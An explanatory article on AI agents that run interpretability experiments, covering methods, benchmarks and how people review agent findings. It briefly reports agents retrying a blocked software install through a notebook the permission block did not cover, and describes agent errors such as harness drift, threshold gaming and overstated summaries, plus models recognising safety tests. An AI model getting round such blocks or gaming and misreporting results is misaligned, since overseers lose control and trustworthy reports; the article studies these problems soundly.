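# AI agents that run interpretability experiments, and how people review their findings

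## The steps of an interpretability experiment and where an agent fits

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model turns its input into its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, contains billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets these weights, so no programmer writes down the rules the model follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules by measuring what happens inside the model as it processes text, and by intervening in that process.

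Since about 2023, researchers have given AI models a growing share of this work. A research agent is a language model, equipped with tools, that chooses, codes, runs and reports experiments over many steps. A person can ask one which parts of a model handle some behaviour and get back a written report with graphs. How much to trust the report depends on what happened at each step.

Safety researchers want to look inside models because behaviour alone can mislead. A model may pass a safety test because it has no harmful goals or because it recognises the test. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle which, because the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't match its internal computation. Barez stresses this problem in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, and gives the example of a doctor who asks a diagnostic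 system why it suspects iron deficiency. A plausible rationalisation is little use, but if the doctor learns that the system relied on what is common in the patient's age group, and knows this patient is an exception, the doctor can catch the mistake.

### What is inside a model

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like this one, and the example has become a standard exercise in the field.

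The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has twelve), and each layer adds something to them. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input, unlike its weights.

Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the final "to" can bring in information from the position of "Mary". Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately, and the units in it are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts its activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

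A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to make later heads attend less to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Single neurons are hard to study because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated inputs, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity (a weighted combination of many neurons) that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to split this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On the example sentence, an SAE might produce one feature for women's names and another for shopping.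 Barez cautions that some SAE features don't correspond to anything a person can interpret.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a name has already appeared.

Experts disagree about how much interpretability research has revealed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that networks may be far easier to understand than his colleagues had assumed. He cited a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken it as a sign of a hopeless tangle, but Cammarata traced its response to a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models' inner workings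 at under 0.01%, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Observing and intervening

The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and converts them into token scores as if that layer were the last. On the example sentence, a researcher can follow the scores layer by layer and see "Mary" overtake "John". The method doesn't change anything in the model.

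In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence, then on a swapped version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". During the second run, the researcher replaces one head's activation with the one saved from the original run, and the model computes the rest as usual. If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", that head carries information that affects the answer.

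Ablation means switching a component off, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many sentences, and measuring how much worse the model's prediction gets. A small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component was unused. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, other heads did some of the copying instead.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding a direction associated with "John" should make the model more likely to end the sentence with "John". Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had fixed one feature at a high value.

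To score a patching experiment, researchers often use the logit difference *d*, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", since e³ ≈ 20. The effect of a patch is then the share of the original difference that it restores:

share restored = (*d* patched − *d* swapped) / (*d* original − *d* swapped)

Suppose *d* is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the swapped one, and patching a single head raises *d* on the swapped run to 1. The patch has restored 4/6 of the difference, or about 67%. A script can compute this, but somebody has to decide whether 67% is enough to conclude that the head is responsible for the behavior.

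Patching, ablation and steering are causal tests, which change a model's internals and measure the effect on its output. The logit lens and probes only observe the internals, so they can find information that the model doesn't use for the task. For example, a probe might detect almost perfectly that the sentence mentions a store, but if a researcher erased that information, the model would probably still answer "Mary". Barez makes the same distinction among newer tools, some of which are read-only and translate activations directly into plain-language answers. Barez would judge an explanation partly by whether a repair based on it fixes the model's error.

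### From question to use

Suppose a team wants to know how a newer model completes the Mary-and-John sentence. The project has nine steps, and the person and the agent have different jobs at each.

1. Question. A person decides what is worth knowing, here which heads let the model choose "Mary". The agent can search earlier work and suggest variations.
2. Hypothesis. The agent proposes claims that an experiment could refute, such as "a few heads in the later layers copy the name that appears only once". The person throws out the vague ones and the ones whose answer is already known.
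3. Plan. The agent drafts a list of test sentences, a causal test, a metric and a comparison, for instance patching randomly chosen heads. The person approves the plan and, ideally, fixes the pass mark before any results exist.
4. Code. The agent writes nearly all of it. The person supplies access to the model, a computing budget and perhaps some trusted library functions.
5. Run. The agent launches the jobs, reads the error messages, repairs its code and tries again, often with nobody watching.
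6. Analysis. The agent computes the scores, draws the plots and judges whether they fit the hypothesis. It may go back to an earlier step several times. A person who looks in at this point can ask for a missing control.
7. Report. The agent writes up the method, the results and a conclusion, and the person edits the text or simply reads it.
8. Review. A second person, or an automated reviewer (a model or agent that checks another agent's work by reading it, re-running it, or both), compares the report with the code and the transcript, which is the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, code, tool calls and outputs. People do this far more slowly than agents produce reports.
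9. Use. A person acts on the finding by publishing it, changing the model, or counting it as evidence about whether the model is safe. Barez would give agents a large part here too: an agent would turn an expert's correction into a hypothesis, find the components responsible, compare ways of editing them, and apply a permanent change. That system is a proposal so far.

OpenAI describes a similar split among its own staff. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that people can assign clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Using OpenAI's internal figures, Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that by mid-August agents in the research division were running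 for 3.1 working days for every human working day. Tasks such as deciding what to do, or whether to continue, made up only a small part of the agents' output. A short planning decision can matter more than a long program, though, and hours and tokens measure only volume.

### Scaffold and experimental harness

The scaffold is the software that runs a research agent, and it consists of the agent's prompts, tools, memory and loop. The experimental harness is everything in an experiment that should stay fixed while researchers compare results: the model version, data, metric code, settings and pass marks. Engineers often call the scaffold a "harness" too, so the two are easy to confuse.

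Giving the agent a longer memory changes the scaffold but not the measurement, so the old and new scores remain comparable. Replacing half the test sentences with easier ones, or editing the function that computes the share restored, changes the harness. Monday's 67% and Friday's 80% then measure different things, and readers can't tell unless they know about the edit. The risk is greater with agents because an agent usually writes much of the harness itself, at the coding step, and can often still edit those files when the results come in.

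Research agents make three errors that matter a great deal for interpretability. Harness drift is a change to the experimental harness that is made during a project and left out of the report. Threshold gaming is choosing a pass mark, metric, subset or random seed after seeing results, or tuning work only to clear a fixed mark. An overstated summary is a written claim stronger than the recorded results support. Human scientists also make these errors, and all three can happen without any intent to deceive.

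### How agents came to do more of the work

The first automated systems did only a small part of the pipeline. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI designed a procedure for using GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much older GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 passages of text along with how strongly a neuron had responded to each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how the neuron would respond to other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual responses.

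Later that year a group at MIT let the model choose its own experiments. Its "automated interpretability agent" could feed any input into an unknown system, look at the response and decide what to try next. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) illustrates this with an artificial neuron. An agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", sees the strongest response to "car", then tests planes and boats and concludes that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel. This is close to the correct label, "ground transportation", but the agent in this example didn't test trains, which travel on the ground but not on roads.

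The group could check such answers because it had built the neurons itself. Its benchmark, FIND, is a collection of functions with known behaviour that imitate computations inside trained networks. Some of the functions have added noise or irregular regions. Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to check against. The agents did better than earlier automated methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Gordon recounts that they tended to get the broad behaviour right and miss the details in noisy or irregular regions, probably because they had sampled too few inputs there. Giving them relevant examples at the start helped considerably. In 2024 some of the same researchers extended the approach to vision models with MAIA, an agent that could also generate and edit test images.

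Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used general coding agents, which can code whatever experiment they need, and have given them research tools such as Goodfire's software for working in live notebooks. These agents can do every step, from forming the hypothesis to writing the report.

The best recent measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would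 take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement, which more closely resemble the start and end of a research project. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can narrowly meet METR's bar without being one its staff would use. Models were also worse than people at scoring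 philosophical arguments.

METR did not test interpretability specifically, so applying these findings to it takes some inference. Patching every head in a model and computing the share restored is a coding task with a checkable result, and current agents should do it well. Deciding whether the sentences were a fair test, or whether 67% means the circuit has been found, is closer to evaluation design.

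## How agents design, run and read interpretability experiments

Most coding agents write a program to a file and run it from start to finish. In interpretability work, the program usually begins by loading a large model, which can take several minutes. If a trivial mistake in a later line crashes the program, the agent has to correct the file and load the model again.

Goodfire's research agent, Scribe, avoids this by working in a notebook, a document made of separate blocks of code ("cells") that share one continuing session. To study the Mary-and-John sentence, Scribe could load GPT-2 in the first cell, save the activations in the second and patch an attention head in the third. If the third cell failed, Scribe could fix and rerun only that cell, because the model and the saved activations would still be in memory. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) calls notebook access the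 biggest lesson from several months of using agents for research.

A notebook also makes the work easier to review. Agents that use scripts tend to create new versions instead of editing old files, which leaves a project full of near-duplicate scripts and loose image files, and a person has to work out which script produced which graph. A notebook keeps the code, the output and the agent's notes together, and Scribe labels each notebook with the time and a description. The record is still imperfect because an agent can run cells out of order or edit one after running it, so a careful reviewer restarts the notebook and runs it from the top.

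Live access also creates a security problem. Goodfire's staff saw agents try to install software through the command line, run into a permission block, and try again through the notebook, which the block didn't cover.

In one early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe example code, the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and told it to find interesting features. Scribe picked out a feature that is active on genes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published the same feature. Agents have an advantage in work like this because they know some biology. A machine-learning specialist might overlook the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent recognises them as the signals that end a protein.

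The company chose these examples, and it doesn't report how often Scribe failed or how the same agent did without a notebook. Goodfire also points out that, even with a notebook, a research agent can't check its conclusions the way a programmer's agent can run tests to check its code, and that agents tend to be optimistic about their own results. Goodfire now sells a later research agent, Silico, which *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises as able to plan and run experiments and to learn over time.

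### Explaining a circuit one component at a time

To find out how often an agent is right, researchers need models whose workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 such models with 163 components in all for an agent to explain.

The answers are known because each model started as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) can do. A compiler turned each program into a small transformer. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, then retrained these models so that their weights look more like an ordinary model's, while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its step and wrote down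 what it does.

At each position, one of the models outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In its circuit, an MLP in the first layer marks each token as 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. For the input c, x, a, the marks are 0, 1, 0 and the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3.

The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and five input-output examples. It has to explain the circuit but doesn't have to find it. Khan and colleagues built a scaffold for this task, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which takes the agent through the same stages for every component. The following run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the MLP of the running-fraction model.

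1. Observe. The agent plans what to record, then writes and runs code that only reads activations. Claude compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 units away from the others, while the outputs for the other letters were within 0.07 of each other.
2. Hypothesise. Claude proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".
3. Validate. The agent has to design a causal test and write down in advance what it expects to see. Claude replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at a "c", and then did the reverse. The two patches had effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means that a patch changes the model's answer as much as swapping the letter itself. Claude judged the hypothesis supported.
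4. Retry. If the test refutes a hypothesis, the agent proposes another, with the failed one in view. HyVE tells it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. After three failed hypotheses it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.
5. Classify. The agent now sees a list of five role tags for the first time and picks one for each component. It also writes a one-sentence description. HyVE hides the tags until this point so that the agent doesn't just choose a label and look for support. Claude chose "indicator", which was correct.
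6. Summarise. The agent describes how information flows through the circuit and what task the whole model performs. Claude answered that the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of descriptions | Correct task | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
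| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have superseded the first three, and Qwen-3-Coder is a small open model that was already less capable than them at the time. Two language models graded the descriptions and the task answers, and the team kept the lower of the two grades. These grades agreed well with human grades on a sample.

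An agent can get most of the tags right by guessing, because three of the five apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. An agent that ran no experiments and answered "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every attention head would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely better. The descriptions are harder to guess, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

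### Why the explanations fail

Most of the agents were good at forming hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers checked whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, though a hypothesis that does can still be wrong. For GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the hypothesis fully followed in 16 of 17 cases. For Qwen, it did in only 7, and the others often fell short because Qwen had added details that it had no evidence for.

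Validation went worse, for two reasons. First, the plans were weak. Two people rated each plan from 0 (doesn't test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it fully), and the averages were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. The raters often disagreed, so the order of Gemini and Claude means little, but GPT-5.4 also came first and Qwen last when language models rated the plans.

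The plan for testing the attention head in the running-fraction model was weak. One agent described this head as attending mainly to "x" tokens, but it attends equally to all earlier positions. It has to, because a head that attended only to "x" tokens would average only ones and output 1 whatever the true fraction was. The plan was to replace the head's output with an average value and check whether the model's answers got worse. They would get worse under either description, so the test shows only that the head matters. Comparing the head's attention to "x" with its attention to other letters would have shown which description was right.

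The second reason was failed code. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but 48% of its code runs ended in an error, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. The agents gave arrays the wrong shape, misused library functions, didn't account for the marker that starts every sequence, or didn't save the result under the required name. HyVE runs each attempt in a fresh process with no saved variables, so the agent has to include all of its setup code every time, and it gets at most five attempts per stage. A live session, like a notebook's, might have helped, but Khan and colleagues didn't try one.

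Both errors reflect a lack of competence rather than an attempt to get a better score, and stronger models will probably make fewer of them. A full run over all 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, so money isn't the bottleneck.

### How much the causal test adds

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE with stages missing. Without the observation stage, Claude named the correct task in 57% of cases instead of 75%, and Gemini in 73% instead of 83%. Without validation, Claude fell to 65% and Gemini to 69%. GPT-5.4 lost only three or four points when either stage was removed. Its small loss without validation makes sense, since a test that crashes can't correct a hypothesis.

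They then compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same information, but Claude Code could choose its own method. It ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

Even so, it named the correct task exactly as often as HyVE, in about 77% of cases. HyVE did better on the tags and descriptions. An agent can evidently identify the task without looking inside the model, because the five examples often reveal it. HyVE is also instructed to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it found. A correct summary of what a model does is therefore poor evidence that the agent has understood how the model does it.

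### A circuit in an ordinary model

The 84 benchmark models are tiny and tidy, so the team also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They chose a circuit that adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Its discoverers published it after the reported training cutoffs of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, which makes it less likely that the agents remembered the answer. (The benchmark leaves out the Mary-and-John circuit because of the same worry.)

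The circuit had ten components, and the team deliberately included some that look important but aren't. For example, the logit lens picks up a signal for the correct sum in the layer-29 MLP's output, but the model gets every sum right even when researchers switch that MLP off.

Three people judged the agents' descriptions. Claude got eight of the ten components right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a logit-lens signal or the position a head attended to as proof that the component caused the answer. A reversal this large suggests that scores on small artificial models may not carry over to real ones, though one circuit isn't enough to rank the agents.

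The retry let Claude revise its explanation of one attention head in layer 16. Claude first proposed that the head carries the third number to the end of the sum, but HyVE rejected this because switching the head off made no difference. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are off. When it switched off all three, accuracy dropped well below the level with only the other two off. The researchers themselves measured 41% accuracy with the two heads off and 12% with all three off.

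### Finding one feature among 131,072

HyVE's agents start with a short list of components, but a researcher often has only a concept in mind, such as "Portuguese", and has to find the part of the model that represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this with sparse autoencoders.

The model under study is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model that Google released in 2024. The SAE for each layer contains 131,072 features. The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. Six tasks are about languages, and the others are about topics such as cats, tax filing, job advertisements and clinical symptoms.

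The agent must submit one feature for each task. It can send up to 64 of its own texts at a time to a measuring tool, which returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent names. A typical agent sends Portuguese texts, notes which features respond, and then tries to rule them out by sending Spanish translations or English texts about Portugal.

The benchmark then compares the agent's choice with an expert reference, a feature that comes from the public catalogue Neuronpedia or that the researchers selected themselves. It gives three scores:

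Rank = 100 × 2*r*(expert) / (*r*(agent) + *r*(expert))

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, *T*(feature) − max(*T*(none), *T*(random))) / 4

In the first formula, *r* is a feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by how strongly they respond to texts with the concept. An agent scores 100 for matching the expert feature and more for beating it.

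AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random control text, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The controls include confusing cases, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

*T* is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept shows up in the model's answers. The evaluators collect answers with the feature added, with nothing added, and with a random direction of the same size added. They credit the feature only for its improvement over the better of the two controls.

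In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature with an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert feature. Its Rank score is 100 × 26 / 655.6, or 3.97. The feature separated all the Portuguese texts from all the controls, so its AUROC is 1 and its Activation score is 100. With the feature added, Gemma's answers averaged a rating of 3.55, compared with 0 for both controls, so the Steering score is 100 × 3.55 / 4, or 88.75. The overall score is the average of the three, 64.2.

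That low Rank score seems harsh, because the feature is in the top 0.5% of the dictionary and steers the model slightly better than the expert feature, which scores 85. A researcher who wanted to make Gemma answer in Portuguese might well prefer this feature to the expert one.

Ten agents each did every task three times. Sol and Luna ran in OpenAI's Codex, and the other eight ran in the coding tool Cursor.

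| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
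| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Scores varied too much between runs to separate the top three. The test dates from September 2026, and the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 have since superseded the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in it. The newer models would probably score higher, since scores roughly followed a general index of model ability, though Tan and colleagues could check this for only four models.

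The agents nearly matched the expert reference at finding features that respond to the right texts. They were far behind on steering, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert reference scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to find features with causal influence. But the agents' tool could only measure activations, so they couldn't test steering before submitting an answer, even though it made up a third of the score. The expert reference also had an advantage on Activation, because the researchers had used the evaluation texts when selecting most of the expert features.

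The same agent often gave different answers to the same question. All three runs ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent. If someone could have picked the best-steering feature from each set of three runs, Grok's steering score would have risen from 31.5 to 46. Goodfire recommends giving several agents the same question, partly for this reason and partly because agreement between them counts as replication. But agents built on the same model may share the same mistakes.

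### Reading the measurements

Claude Opus 5 handled the "cat" task well. Its first candidate, feature 19127, had an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill, slightly above the expert feature's 31.0. Opus then tested both features on texts that contain the letters "cat" but no animal. Feature 19127 reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter", while the expert feature reached 1.3 and 0. Opus rejected feature 19127 and submitted the expert feature.

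Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected feature, 19127, detects the letters "cat", but another of their records makes this doubtful. In the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same number because it was active on everything. Its activation reached 35.3 on an English text about buying fruit and vegetables and 39.8 on the Spanish translation, and neither text contains "cat". Feature 19127 may simply respond to most text. Opus was right to reject it either way, but "Copycat" contains "cat", so it can't show whether the letters matter. An agent would need a control text without those letters to test that.

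Opus 5 made a clear mistake on the Portuguese task. It chose sensible test texts: a short Portuguese passage about going to a bakery, with Spanish and English translations. Its candidate feature had an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. A feature for Portuguese shouldn't respond most strongly to English, but Opus submitted it anyway. It scored 13.9 overall and 0 for steering, and Gemma kept answering in English when the evaluators added the feature. Kimi K3 ran almost the same experiment on a different feature and got 26.3 for Portuguese, 1.8 for Spanish and 0 for English. It submitted that feature, which turned out to be the expert feature.

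GLM-5.2 made a similar error when choosing a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.3 on a control text that described a patient's job, family and habits but no symptoms, and GLM dismissed this as negligible. The feature apparently responds to the style of a medical record. When the evaluators added the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma answered as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

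In both cases, the agent had designed a good control and already had the decisive number. A reviewer could catch the error by looking at the table of activations, without rerunning anything.

More searching didn't reliably improve scores. Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per task and Kimi only 39, but Kimi scored higher. Tan and colleagues credit success to careful testing of hypotheses, but their comparison of two Claude models suggests that testing doesn't help much if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. When Opus 5 came across the expert feature, it usually tested it directly, while Sonnet 5 often passed over it without a test. Yet Opus chose the expert feature in 25 of 60 runs and Sonnet in 24. In 27 runs, Opus tested the expert feature and then chose another one.

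### An agent that finds features and describes them

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that uses one agent to find features and another to explain them. FeatureFinder compares groups of texts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages, and lists the features that differ most between them. FeatureExplainer starts from a one-line description of a feature, writes texts that should and shouldn't activate it, measures the result and revises the description up to four times.

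According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, a revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models superseded all three long ago. A more basic problem is that each comparison had one original description and four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. With Gemini and Claude, the original and each revision came first about equally often, as chance would predict. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than chance would predict.

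The scores behind the comparison are also unstable. In one case, two revisions described a feature in almost the same words, as detecting informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. When the first was tested, the feature was 2.2 standard deviations more active on the texts that should activate it than on the controls, but when the second was tested, it was 0.7 standard deviations less active. The agent writes its own test texts, so a description's score depends heavily on which texts it writes.

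FeatureFinder has better evidence, because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando could check it against known answers. Other researchers had spent about a day analysing a small code-writing model by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. FeatureFinder found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed responds to single and double quotation marks alike, so comparing the two kinds can't reveal it. In general, the method finds only features that differ between the groups someone thought to compare.

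### Whether looking inside helps the agent

An agent can also study a model from the outside, by changing the input and watching the output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools for reading activations improve on that in a related task, where agents judge explanations of a model's behaviour. Some agents could consult an activation oracle, a model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. Others got a list of active SAE features, or descriptions of individual activations in words. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT as the model under study, none of the three tools improved the agent's performance, whether it could make two calls per claim or ten.

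*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, likewise finds no clear gains for agents from current tools of this kind and treats the problem as open. But all three tools in the experiment only read activations. The closest evidence on causal tests comes from HyVE, where leaving out this validation lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 points, depending on the model.

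## Whether an agent has discovered an explanation or remembered it

Ordinary language models don't come with known correct explanations of their parts, so the obvious way to check an agent's explanation of an attention head in GPT-2 is to compare it with one that human researchers have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent, scored it this way and then examined how reliable the score was. The agent did fairly well, but so did a system that designed no experiments, and the model behind both had memorised at least one of the published answers.

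### Scoring an agent against published circuits

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model that newer ones have long since replaced. For each task it received 20 example prompts and a list of the components in the circuit, so it had to explain the circuit but not find it. It studied one component at a time. It could apply the logit lens, patch activations, see how strongly a head attends to each token, and look up each token's position in a prompt. In each round it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose the next experiments.

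One of the components was head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (head 9.9), which helps complete the Mary-and-John sentence. The agent saw that at the final "to", the head attends mostly to the recipient's name. It then wrote sentences about talking instead of giving, sentences with three people, and sentences about companies. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and promotes that name as the next word, but doesn't do this for companies. The published label is "name mover head", meaning a head that attends to the recipient's name and copies it.

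Once every component had a description, Claude grouped the components by function, using only the descriptions and the attached evidence. Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses.

| Task | Example and correct answer | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a drink to": "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Same kind of sentence | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
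| Greater-than | "from the year 1732 to the year 17": any number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE": "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | "What color is the pencil?" after a list of objects: "blue" | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "Box F contains the", after a list of boxes: "apple" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

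Another language model, GPT-5, acted as the judge. It compared each of the agent's explanations with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit and picked the closest match. The agent got credit if the human researchers had assigned the component to that group. GPT-5 also matched the agent's descriptions of whole groups, and a separate calculation measured how much the agent's grouping overlapped with the published one. The team repeated the component analysis three times for every task, and the agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, about 14 per component.

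For comparison, the team gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results from ten prompts, with randomly chosen sentences for the patching, and had it write its explanations in a single pass. This one-shot system did about as well as the agent, but neither consistently matched the human analyses.

The judge's multiple-choice format makes some of the credit easy to get. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the MLPs and the other all the heads. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a single group, which fetches the right object and copies it to the end. An agent that gave this description for every head would score 63%.

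### When the published answer is incomplete

Some disagreements came from flaws in the answer key. The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes head 2.6 as a "previous-token head", which copies information from one token to the next. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples of general text. It attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent that reports a mixed pattern may score lower than one that just answers "previous token".

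The large group in the entity-tracking circuit has the same problem. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 of its heads on 500 examples, and 28 of them gave the correct object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples. One head did so in 2% of them. The published analysis also lists another head, 11.23, in three of its four groups, so it isn't clear what the single right answer for that head would be.

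Even a careful analysis may be only one of several correct ones. On small networks trained for simple tasks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied groups of neurons in pre-trained language models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. It also found that two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting their values to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs, gave completely different results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit explanations change when researchers make different but defensible choices of method.

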